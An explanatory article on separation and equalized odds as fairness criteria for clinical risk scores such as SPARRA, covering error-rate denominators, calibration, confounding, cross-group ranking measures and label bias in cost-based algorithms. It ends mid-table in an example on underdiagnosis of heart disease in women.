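# Separation as a fairness criterion for clinical risk scores, and how controlling for confounders changes what a disparity means

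## Background: clinical risk scores, their errors and comparisons between groups

A clinical risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease or will have some medical event within a set period. Doctors and health services use these scores to decide who gets a scan, a drug or an extra appointment. A score that works badly for one group can lead to that group getting less care, so researchers audit scores by comparing their errors between ethnic groups, between women and men, or between poor and prosperous districts. Many of these audits use separation, the requirement that patients with the same outcome receive the same distribution of scores whatever their group. But the groups also differ in age, illness and deprivation, which all affect how much care people need. A difference in errors may be due more to these factors than to how well the score works for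 either group.

### From a probability to a decision

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of an outcome over a stated period. Nobody can measure a patient's risk directly, as a nurse measures blood pressure. A model estimates it from how often the condition or outcome occurred among other people with similar features. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, stress that changing the definition of "similar" changes the same person's risk, often greatly. A single patient cannot prove a score wrong, because someone with a 5% risk who ends up in hospital may be the one in twenty expected to. Finding errors in a score requires counting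 outcomes over many patients.

Scotland has had a national prognostic score since 2006. SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance, from 1 to 99%, of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland, the national health agency, calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, according to an audit of the score, *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024). The score uses hospital records, prescriptions, long-term conditions, age, sex and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, but not ethnicity. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) found that age, the time since the last emergency admission and the number of earlier visits to an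 emergency department were among the most influential inputs to the fourth version. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and plan care for those at risk.

Doctors usually decide who gets an intervention by applying a decision threshold to each patient's predicted probability. Only patients at or above the threshold get the intervention. For example, if a practice invites every patient whose yearly risk of emergency admission is 20% or more to a review with the family doctor, a patient at 23% gets the review but a patient at 17% does not.

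Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the decision threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds, because it reflects a view of how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Setting the threshold at a probability t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t interventions on patients who would not have had the event for every one on a patient who would, which is four at a threshold of 20% and nine at 10%. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about this trade-off. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and so how extensive the surgery should be, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%.

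Raising the threshold means that a score misses more patients but causes fewer needless reviews. An audit at a threshold that no doctor uses therefore doesn't describe real decisions. Scottish family doctors once had an incentive to review patients with scores between 40 and 60, a band intended to pick up people whom the practice did not already know were at high risk. Thoma and colleagues audited a simpler, hypothetical rule with a single cutoff, which they varied across the whole range of scores.

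A review may not benefit the patient. Wales has a comparable tool, PRISM, which sorts a practice's patients into four levels of risk. The trial protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model* (2013), matches each level to a different kind of care, from supported self-care near the bottom to individual case management at the top. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (2018) reports the results of the randomised trial, which covered 32 practices and 230,099 participants. Emergency admissions rose by about 1% after practices began to use the tool, and the cost to the health service rose by £76 per participant. A patient whom a score misses therefore loses a review, but the effect on the patient's health depends on what the review would have achieved.

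### Counting the errors

R is the risk score, Y is the recorded outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and A is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared for fairness, such as ethnicity or sex.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients at the practice with the 20% threshold, 100 have an emergency admission over the following year and 900 do not. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is therefore 10%. This is close to the Scottish data of Liley and colleagues, where 9% of cases were followed by an emergency admission or a death within the year. A confusion table counts the patients by the practice's decision and by whether they had an emergency admission.

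| | Emergency admission (Y = 1) | No emergency admission (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review (R at or above 20%) | 70 true positives | 180 false positives | 250 |
| Not flagged (R below 20%) | 30 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Everything else is a matter of dividing one cell by one total, and the choice of total is where the trouble starts.

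| Rate | Among which patients? | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | Those who had an admission | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| False negative rate | Those who had an admission | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| False positive rate | Those who had no admission | 180 / 900 | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Those whom the score flagged | 70 / 250 | 28% |
| False omission rate | Those whom the score did not flag | 30 / 750 | 4% |

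The true positive, false negative and false positive rates condition on the outcome. Each is calculated among patients with the same outcome, as the share whom the score placed on a given side of the threshold. The positive predictive value and the false omission rate condition on the prediction, so each is the share of patients on one side of the threshold who turned out to have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe the difference in terms of time. Sensitivity looks back from an outcome that was unknown when the score was calculated, while the predictive value looks forward from a score the doctor already has. A doctor with a flagged patient therefore wants the predictive value, while someone checking whether the score misses sick people in a certain group wants the false negative rate. Separation concerns rates that, like the false negative rate, condition on the outcome.

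The false negative rate and the false omission rate have the same numerator, 30 patients, but the first is 30% and the second 4%. Similarly, the false positive rate is 20%, but 180 of the 250 flagged patients had no admission, so the false discovery rate (one minus the positive predictive value) is 72%. The same kind of gap appeared in practice with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the results of a later check on 38,455 hospitalisations, which found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 17% of the patients without sepsis set off the alarm, yet about 88% of alarms were false. Sepsis was rare, at about 7% of hospitalisations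 if one works back from these numbers, so the small fraction of patients without it who set off the alarm outnumbered the patients with it whom the model caught. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026) draws the same distinction for drug-safety monitoring, where even a modest false positive rate can mean a great deal of checking when there are many reports.

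Published work on fairness often mixes these rates up, so readers should check the denominator every time. Thoma and colleagues correctly define the false omission rate as P(Y = 1 | R < c) for a cutoff c, but their results call it the "false negative rate". When they report a higher false negative rate for urban residents than for rural ones, they mean that a larger share of low-scoring urban residents went on to have an admission, not that the score missed a larger share of urban admissions. The glossary in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of bias in models built on health records, equates specificity with the false negative rate (80% and 30% in the table above). It also treats "predictive equality", which concerns false positive rates, as another name for "predictive parity", which concerns predictive values. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare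 Through Machine Learning* (2022) uses a third denominator, the whole group, to define the false negative rate, which would make it 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

These mistakes can change the conclusion of an audit. Suppose that in another group of 1,000 patients, 200 are admitted, and the score again catches 70% of admissions and wrongly flags 20% of the other patients. It misses 60 admissions and leaves 700 patients unflagged, so the false omission rate is 8.6%, over twice the earlier 4%. An auditor who labels that figure a false negative rate will conclude that the score misses admissions twice as often in this group, when it misses 30% in both. The same error can also hide a difference between groups. In a group of 1,000 with only 50 admissions, a score that misses 30 of them and leaves 750 patients unflagged has a false omission rate of 4%, the same as at the practice, although it has missed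 60% of the admissions.

Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, advise clinicians to focus less on the names of fairness measures and more on which quantity a study compares. That seems right, since Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. Of these, 33 depend on a threshold.

### Calibration

The rates in the table measure the quality of decisions, but we can also check the probabilities themselves for calibration, which needs no threshold. A score is calibrated if, among patients given a risk of r, a share r have the outcome. For example, of 200 patients with a score of 15%, about 30 should have an emergency admission.

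A score can pass this test in a whole population but fail it within groups, because overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another. Chakradeo and colleagues cite the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, an American score for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk for White patients and underestimated it for Black patients. Auditors therefore plot predicted against observed risk separately for each group.

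Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. A score that gave each of the 1,000 patients at the practice a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated in that population but no help in choosing whom to review. A score can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. When Van Calster and colleagues checked the ovarian tumour model on 894 women, it assigned the higher probability to the malignant case in 91% of pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

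### Comparing groups

To compare two groups, an auditor fills in a confusion table for each, calculates the same rate from both tables, and subtracts one from the other. The result is the unadjusted gap, which doesn't account for other differences between the groups. Of the 20 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 12 used fairness measures, and nine of these compared rates from the confusion table to test separation.

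The groups in such a comparison rarely differ in only one respect. Some of the other variables may be confounders, which *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* (2023) defines as common causes of the exposure and the outcome, or proxies for such causes. If heavy coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, they will have more lung cancer even if coffee is harmless, because smoking is a confounder.

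A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. A salty diet raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes strokes, so blood pressure mediates the effect of a salty diet on strokes.

A collider is a common effect of two things. For example, smoking and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, can both lead to kidney disease. Among women with kidney disease, those who never smoked are more likely to have had pre-eclampsia than those who smoked, because something else must have damaged their kidneys. Smoking can therefore appear to protect against pre-eclampsia even when it does not.

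The same statistical adjustment has different effects depending on whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. Holding a confounder fixed removes a distortion, while holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect under study. Holding a collider fixed introduces a distortion, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024) warns. The data alone often cannot show which kind of variable it is. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* (2024) notes that telling a confounder from a mediator depends on knowing how the disease develops.

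Age does not cause ethnicity, so it is not a common cause of ethnicity and hospital admission, and therefore not a confounder in the strict sense. Fairness audits use the word more loosely, for any variable, such as age, that affects the outcome or the score's errors and is distributed differently across the groups. If a score misses a larger share of admissions among older patients, and one group is older than another, the score will miss a larger share of admissions in the older group even if it performs equally well for people of the same age in both.

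Suppose an audit uses the correct denominators and finds a false negative rate of 40% in one group and 30% in another, so the score misses a larger share of sick patients in the first group. The score may be at fault, but the difference may also arise because the groups differ in age or illness, or because hospital records capture sickness better in one group than in the other.

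## The separation criterion and its forms

Separation requires that patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. A score that misses 40% of the admissions in one group and 30% in another fails this requirement. The condition is R ⊥ A | Y, which means that the score R is independent of group A given the outcome Y. Once we know whether a patient had an admission, the score should carry no further information about the patient's ethnicity or sex.

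Two other criteria use the same three variables. Independence, R ⊥ A, requires every group to have the same distribution of scores, regardless of patients' outcomes. Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, requires patients with the same score to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. A score that is calibrated within each group always satisfies sufficiency, because a given score then corresponds to the same risk in every group. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, pair sufficiency with calibration in subgroups, and separation with equalized odds, the version of separation for yes/no decisions. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency.

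The usual argument for separation starts from the fact that a flawless score can fail independence. Suppose that 20% of patients in a poor district and 10% in a rich one will have an emergency admission. A flawless score would flag exactly those patients, and would fail independence because it flagged twice the share of patients in the poor district. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise this objection and also point out that independence lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the same share of each is chosen. Separation, which a flawless score always satisfies, allows the score to correlate with group only as far as the outcome accounts for the correlation. Patients in the poor district may have higher scores on average because more of them will have an admission, but those who will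 not have one should score no higher than their counterparts in the rich district.

### Equalized odds and weaker versions

Let Ŷ be 1 for the patients whom a practice flags at a threshold t (R ≥ t) and 0 for everyone else. If the scores of patients who have an admission follow the same distribution in groups a and b, the same share of them lies above t in both. This is equally true of patients who have no admission. Separation therefore implies two equations:

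P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper equation requires equal true positive rates across groups, and therefore equal false negative rates. The lower one requires equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues call the two conditions together equalized odds.

They also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the upper equation. Their main example is lending, where Y = 1 means that a borrower repays, so equal opportunity gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group. In a score for emergency admissions, Y = 1 is a bad event, but a flag still leads to a useful review. Equal opportunity then requires that patients heading for an admission have the same chance of a review in every group. Keeping only the lower equation makes more sense when the intervention itself can do harm,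 such as extensive surgery for a tumour that turns out to be benign. An auditor may then care most that false positive rates are equal across groups.

Another relaxation drops the threshold and compares average scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define balance for the positive class as groups having the same mean score among people who have the outcome, and balance for the negative class as groups having the same mean score among people who do not. They reason that people who behave or fare alike should get comparable treatment, and that the unaffected members of one group have done nothing to warrant higher scores than the unaffected members of another. Separation implies both kinds of balance, but the converse is false. Suppose that every woman who will be admitted scores 30%, while half of the men who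 will be admitted score 10% and the other half score 50%. The mean is 30% for both sexes, but a threshold of 20% flags all of these women and only half of these men.

### The whole score and a single threshold

Equalized odds at one threshold is also weaker than separation of the whole score. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. Hardt and colleagues show that a score satisfies separation exactly when the ROC curves of all groups pass through the same point at every threshold. Equalized odds at one threshold requires the curves to pass through the same point only at that threshold.

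At a threshold of 20%, a hypothetical score catches 70% of admissions and wrongly flags 20% of other patients, among both men and women. At 40%, it wrongly flags 8% of both, but catches 50% of the men's admissions and 30% of the women's. An audit at 20% would find no gap. If a practice ran short of appointments and moved to 40%, the share of admissions caught would be 20 percentage points lower for women than for men, even though the score hadn't changed. Clinicians chose thresholds from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumour model, so finding no gap at one threshold is little evidence that there is none at the thresholds other doctors use.

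Separation requires the curves to agree at each threshold. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "identical" and use "matching" for curves that only trace the same line. Suppose that men and women have identical curves and that someone then adds ten percentage points to every woman's score. The order of the women's scores stays the same, so their curve does not move. But a woman now reaches the 20% threshold with an original score of 10%, so both her chance of a deserved review and her chance of a needless one rise.

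A score that fails equalized odds can still support decisions that satisfy it. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues does this by changing the rule that turns scores into decisions, without changing the model. If the groups' ROC curves cross, the practice can set each group's threshold to match the crossing point. Otherwise, it has to randomize some decisions.

For example, take a score that works better for men than for women.

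| Group and threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Men, 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Men, 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Men, 10% | 35% | 85% |

If the men's curve lies above the women's throughout, the only fixed thresholds that give equal rates are the useless ones that flag everybody or nobody. But the practice can equalize the rates by tossing a coin for each man to decide whether the 40% or the 10% threshold applies to him. Men's false positive rate is then the average of 5% and 35%, which is 20%, and their true positive rate is the average of 55% and 85%, which is 70%, the same as the women's rates. Men scoring 40% or above always get a review, men scoring below 10% never do, and those in between have an even chance.

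This achieves equalized odds by missing more of the men's admissions, while women's care does not change. Hardt and colleagues state that, in general, the best rates available under equalized odds follow whichever group's curve is lowest at each point. Equal opportunity requires a smaller sacrifice and no coin flip. The practice could raise the men's threshold to some value between 20% and 40% at which it catches 70% of their admissions, and fewer men would then have a needless review.

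The coin also creates differences between individuals. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that when the randomization differs between groups, members of one group cannot get the odds available to the other. In the example, a man with a score of 15% has a 50% chance of a review, while a woman with the same score has no chance. At 30%, the woman is certain to get a review and the man is not. The practice would also have to record each patient's group and use it openly in the decision. For ethnicity, the decision would then use a characteristic that SPARRA leaves out of the score.

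### Separation when the characteristic is age

Age is continuous, and dividing it into bands discards information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses regression to measure separation. The paper tests whether models that detect disease in chest X-rays rely on age as a shortcut in place of signs of the disease. It uses separation rather than independence because age may itself cause some of the conditions.

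Their measure uses the model's yes/no predictions. A logistic regression on age, fitted only to patients who have the condition, estimates how the true positive rate changes with age. Another, fitted only to patients without the condition, does the same for the false positive rate. The separation value s is the mean of the absolute values of the two age coefficients, and zero means neither rate has a trend with age. Over Δ years, the change is a factor of e^(sΔ), so a value of 0.01 gives a factor of e^0.1 per decade, or a change of about 10.5%.

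Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance, but a logistic coefficient measures a change in odds. If a model catches 70% of cases at age 50, a 10.5% rise in the odds means it catches about 72% at age 60, a much smaller difference than "10.5%" suggests. When the rate is low, the percentage changes in the odds and in the rate are nearly equal, so a false positive rate of 5% would rise by about a tenth, to 5.5%. Readers need the underlying rates to judge how serious a given value is.

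The initial X-ray models had separation values between 0.01 and 0.02. Brown and colleagues then changed the training data for the model that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs. In one version, they preferentially removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, until patients with and without effusion differed in average age by 11 years. In another, they matched the ages. Among models whose internal features encoded age about equally well, the average separation value was 0.0384 after training on the skewed data and 0.0016 with the matched data. So the measure picks up a dependence on age that comes from the training data.

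It can miss other patterns, such as a model that does worst for both the youngest and the oldest patients. The coefficient might then be near zero, because the regression measures only a steady rise or fall with age. Taking absolute values also hides whether each rate rises or falls. If the true and false positive rates both rise with age, the model flags older people more readily. If the true positive rate falls while the false positive rate rises, the model is worse at telling sick from healthy among older people. These two models can have the same separation value, so an audit should report the coefficient for each rate separately.

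### Ranking patients across groups

Some services have no threshold and work down a list from the highest score until the appointments run out. They need the score to rank patients with the outcome above patients without it. A standard measure of ranking is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Many audits compute the AUC within each group, which leaves out every comparison between patients in different groups.

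Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose the xAUC, the probability that a patient with the outcome in group a scores higher than a patient without it in group b. They trained a heart disease score on data from the Framingham study. Its AUC was 0.768 within each sex, but it ranked men with the outcome above women without it in 79.5% of pairs, and women with the outcome above men without it in 73.7%. Under separation the two figures would be equal, because men and women with the same outcome would have the same distribution of scores.

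Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, extend the idea to studies that record when an event happens. Such studies lose sight of some patients, who move away or are still well when the study ends. Statisticians call these patients censored. The usual measure of ranking here is the concordance index, the probability that whoever has the event earlier also has the higher score. Wang and colleagues split it by the group of each patient in the pair to obtain the cross-group concordance index:

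xCI(a, b) = P(R_i > R_j | T_i < T_j, A_i = a, A_j = b)

T is the time of the event, patient i belongs to group a, and patient j belongs to group b. To estimate the index, an auditor takes the pairs in which it is known who had the event first and calculates the share that the score orders correctly. For example, if one patient has a stroke in year three and another leaves the study in year five without having had one, the first patient had the event first. If the second patient had left in year two, the order would be unknown. The order is more likely to be known when the event is early, so Wang and colleagues weight each pair by the inverse of the probability that its order is known.

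The ordinary concordance index is an average of the cross-group and within-group values, each weighted by its share of the pairs. If people in one group rarely have the event before people in another, pairs with that order have little effect on the overall index, which can be good even when the risk score ranks those pairs poorly.

Wang and colleagues calculated the index for ten-year stroke risk among Black and White participants in three American cohorts. They also calculated it for PREVENT, the American Heart Association's cardiovascular risk equations, in about 20,000 patients. The stroke figures below come from a Cox model, a standard regression model for the time until an event.

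| Comparison | Stroke model | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Within one group | Black: 0.718 | Men: 0.745 |
| Within the other group | White: 0.754 | Women: 0.825 |
| Across groups, one direction | Black participant first: 0.835 | Man first: 0.815 |
| Across groups, the reverse | White participant first: 0.622 | Woman first: 0.755 |

In pairs of one Black and one White participant, the model had given the higher score to the person who had a stroke first in 83% of cases when that person was Black and 62% when that person was White. PREVENT ranked more accurately among women than among men, but when it compared a woman with a man, it was more accurate if the man had the event first. If a clinic used these rankings to allocate preventive care, it would tend to place White patients too low in the stroke example and women too low in the PREVENT example.

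### What the asymmetry shows when true risks differ

An accurate score can produce a large asymmetry if one group has a higher risk. For example, among 200 patients in a poor district, half might have a true risk of 40% and half 15%, while among 200 in a rich district, half have a risk of 20% and half 5%. If each patient's score equals their true risk, the score correctly orders 88% of the poor-rich pairs in which only the poor patient has the outcome, but only 47% of those in which only the rich patient has it. In the other 53% of this second group of pairs, the poor patient who stayed well had a higher true risk than the rich patient who fell ill.

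The same pattern appears outside medicine. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The model was well calibrated for both Black and White defendants, but it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than White defendants who reoffended violently in 60% of pairs. It ranked White defendants who did not reoffend as safer than Black defendants who reoffended violently in 81% of pairs.

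With event times, the index can be asymmetric even when a score satisfies separation, meaning that patients with the same event time have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Suppose strokes come mostly early in one group and late in the other. When the patient from the early group has a stroke first, the two strokes are usually years apart, and the patients are easy to rank by score. When the patient from the late group has a stroke first, the strokes tend to be close together, and the patients are harder to rank. The index will then be higher for the early group. The gap in this index is therefore a looser test of separation than the gap in xAUC.

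In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model, raising the scores of everyone in group a improves xCI(a, b), worsens xCI(b, a) and leaves both within-group values unchanged. They found the same trade-off in data on deaths among 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. A risk model that included sex ranked 80% of pairs correctly when the man died first but only 43% when the woman did, which is worse than guessing. Leaving sex out changed these figures to 64% and 63% and barely affected ranking within each sex. The gap closed partly because the model got worse at ranking pairs in which the man died first. When Wang and colleagues altered two blood measurements so that they revealed a patient's sex, the gap returned, at 31 percentage points, even though sex was not an input.

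Whether the original gap was unfair depends on why the model gave men higher scores, which the index cannot show. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this point with two imaginary lending systems. In one, the most accurate score uses the applicant's group directly. In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines repayment but is distributed differently between groups. They choose the numbers so that score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution in both systems. Both scores therefore fail separation by the same amount, and no test that uses only these three variables can distinguish them.

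The stroke result therefore has two possible explanations. The model may overstate Black participants' risk relative to White participants', or Black participants may have had strokes sooner for reasons the model captured correctly. Checking calibration within each group would help decide between them. Wang and colleagues consider the index important only where patients compete for places, such as on waiting lists and in referral queues. They note that calibration and error rates at the threshold may matter more when everyone eligible can have the service.

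### The case for separation in allocating care

The most developed medical argument for separation, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019), starts from the principle that a policy should give every group the same expected benefit. The paper defines a patient's expected benefit as 1, minus a penalty α₀ times the probability of a false positive and a penalty α₁ times the probability of a false negative. It then compares groups separately among patients with and without the outcome. A patient with the outcome can suffer only a false negative, so the expected benefit among these patients is 1 − α₁ × (false negative rate). Among patients without the outcome, it is 1 − α₀ × (false positive rate). The penalties are the same for everyone, so groups benefit equally in both comparisons exactly when they have equal false negative rates and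 equal false positive rates, which is equalized odds.

If a missed admission lowers the benefit by 0.5 on this scale, a group with a false negative rate of 30% has an expected benefit of 0.85 among its sick patients, and a group with a rate of 40% has 0.80. The argument depends on comparing sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy patients. Suppose that a needless review lowers the benefit by 0.05, and that two groups both have a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, but base rates of 10% and 20%. Averaged over all patients, the benefit is 0.976 in the healthier group and 0.962 in the sicker one. Both error rates are the same in the two groups, so this difference comes entirely from how common illness is in each.

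Pfohl and colleagues admit that their formula oversimplifies clinical decisions, because it leaves out limits on capacity and what patients want, and treats a correct flag as equally valuable to everyone. If reviews prevent admissions in one group but not in another, the benefits are unequal even when true positive rates are equal. The Welsh PRISM trial is a reason to take differences in benefit seriously, since emergency admissions rose slightly after practices began using the tool. Equal averages may also hide unequal treatment of smaller subgroups or individuals. Pfohl and colleagues propose a stricter condition, under which a patient's prediction would stay the same if the patient had belonged to another group, provided that the outcome would have stayed the same too. Checking this condition requires causal assumptions that nobody can test with health records alone.

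Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives a decision-maker who wants accurate decisions an incentive to collect better data on the worst-served group, because it limits every group to the performance available for that one. This is persuasive for a bank, which loses money when it classifies borrowers badly. In the coin-toss example, though, much of the harm falls on the men whose admissions the practice misses. The health service may notice little of it, so it has less incentive to improve the score for women.

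Wang and colleagues apply two principles from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to care. Under the difference principle, inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. This supports identifying the sickest patients accurately, but it is a poor argument for equalizing error rates whatever the consequences. The principle is usually read as judging an arrangement by how well the worst-off fare, and by that standard, missing more men's admissions achieves nothing if women's care stays the same.

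Fair equality of opportunity is a better fit. Rawls held that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Wang and colleagues apply this to medicine by asking that patients with similar clinical need have a similar chance of being correctly prioritized, whatever their group. Need takes the place of talent. Separation compares these chances across groups among patients with the same outcome, so the argument holds only to the extent that a recorded stroke or hospital admission is a good measure of need.

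## Clinical need and the recorded outcome

Clinical need can mean how ill a patient is or how much care would help. Sicker patients usually benefit more from care, but a dying patient may gain little from an extra review, while someone with early diabetes may gain a lot. Health records don't directly measure illness or benefit. They list events such as admissions, diagnoses and bills, and a developer picks one of these as the outcome Y for the score to predict.

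Let N be 1 for patients who need the care on offer and 0 for everyone else. The argument that separation protects patients in need has two premises, that the score satisfies separation (R ⊥ A | Y) and that the record captures need equally well in every group (Y ⊥ A | N). The conclusion is that patients with the same need have the same distribution of scores in every group (R ⊥ A | N).

An auditor can check the premise about scores with ordinary data, but the premise about the record is much harder to check because no database contains N. A proxy label is an outcome used in place of the real target. Label bias means the relationship between the proxy and the target differs between groups.

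### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known case of label bias in medicine involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its use at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for enrolment, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

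The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Ideally, health systems would estimate how much each patient would gain from the programme. Because this is difficult, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. The algorithm used cost in place of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were much sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

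Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach care even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also contribute to the gap. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

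The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation behind this figure replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Changing the label had a smaller effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different outcome, and looked at the patients each placed in the top 3%.

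| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

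This audit held the score fixed and compared illness, so it tested sufficiency with respect to need. Obermeyer and colleagues chose this test because the score was meant to find people with complex health needs. A test of separation would have held illness fixed and compared scores, and it can give a different result. Black patients in the study were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. Even if a score satisfies separation with respect to need, members of a sicker group will tend to be sicker at the same score. For example, 28% of the patients flagged at the practice with the 20% threshold had an admission. With the same error rates but a base rate of 20% instead of 10%, 47% would have. The $1,801 difference is better evidence about separation. Since the score tracked cost, Black patients probably had lower scores than equally ill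 White patients.

### The causal account

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a biased proxy by its causal connections to need and group. Cost is downstream of need because illness leads to medical bills. A downstream proxy Y is unbiased if group A is related to it only through need N, written Y ⊥ A | N. Cost fails this condition because race is also related to cost through access to care.

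A proxy can also be upstream of the real target. For example, a developer who wants to predict kidney failure in ten years may have only this year's kidney function. The condition is then N ⊥ A | Y, so patients with the same kidney function today must have the same chance of later kidney failure regardless of group.

These definitions affect how to interpret a test of sufficiency. If a downstream proxy is unbiased, a score that fails the test on the proxy also fails it on need. Passing on the proxy is weaker evidence about need, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. Mhasawade and colleagues argue that, under some further assumptions, a score that satisfies sufficiency on a biased proxy must violate it on need.

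They also tried a common remedy, giving the model the patient's race, on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Among patients with the same score from a cost model without race, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made costs equal at the 55th percentile, so an auditor who checked only costs would have called it an improvement. But it also widened the gap in illness, probably because the model could now lower Black patients' scores to match their lower costs.

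Detecting the problem this way requires at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as one. This is doubtful, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. In the original study, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap at equal scores was larger than the measured one, and the main finding would still hold.

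### How underdiagnosis distorts error rates

*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) gives the example of heart disease, which goes undiagnosed more often in women than in men. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women have heart disease. Their medical records show the disease in all 200 men but in only 150 of the women, and list the other 50 women as healthy. Among men, a risk score misses 30% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients. Its error rates for women depend on how the 50 undiagnosed women score.

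| Group | Undiagnosed women flagged | Measured false negative rate | True false negative rate | Measured false positive rate | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | – | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
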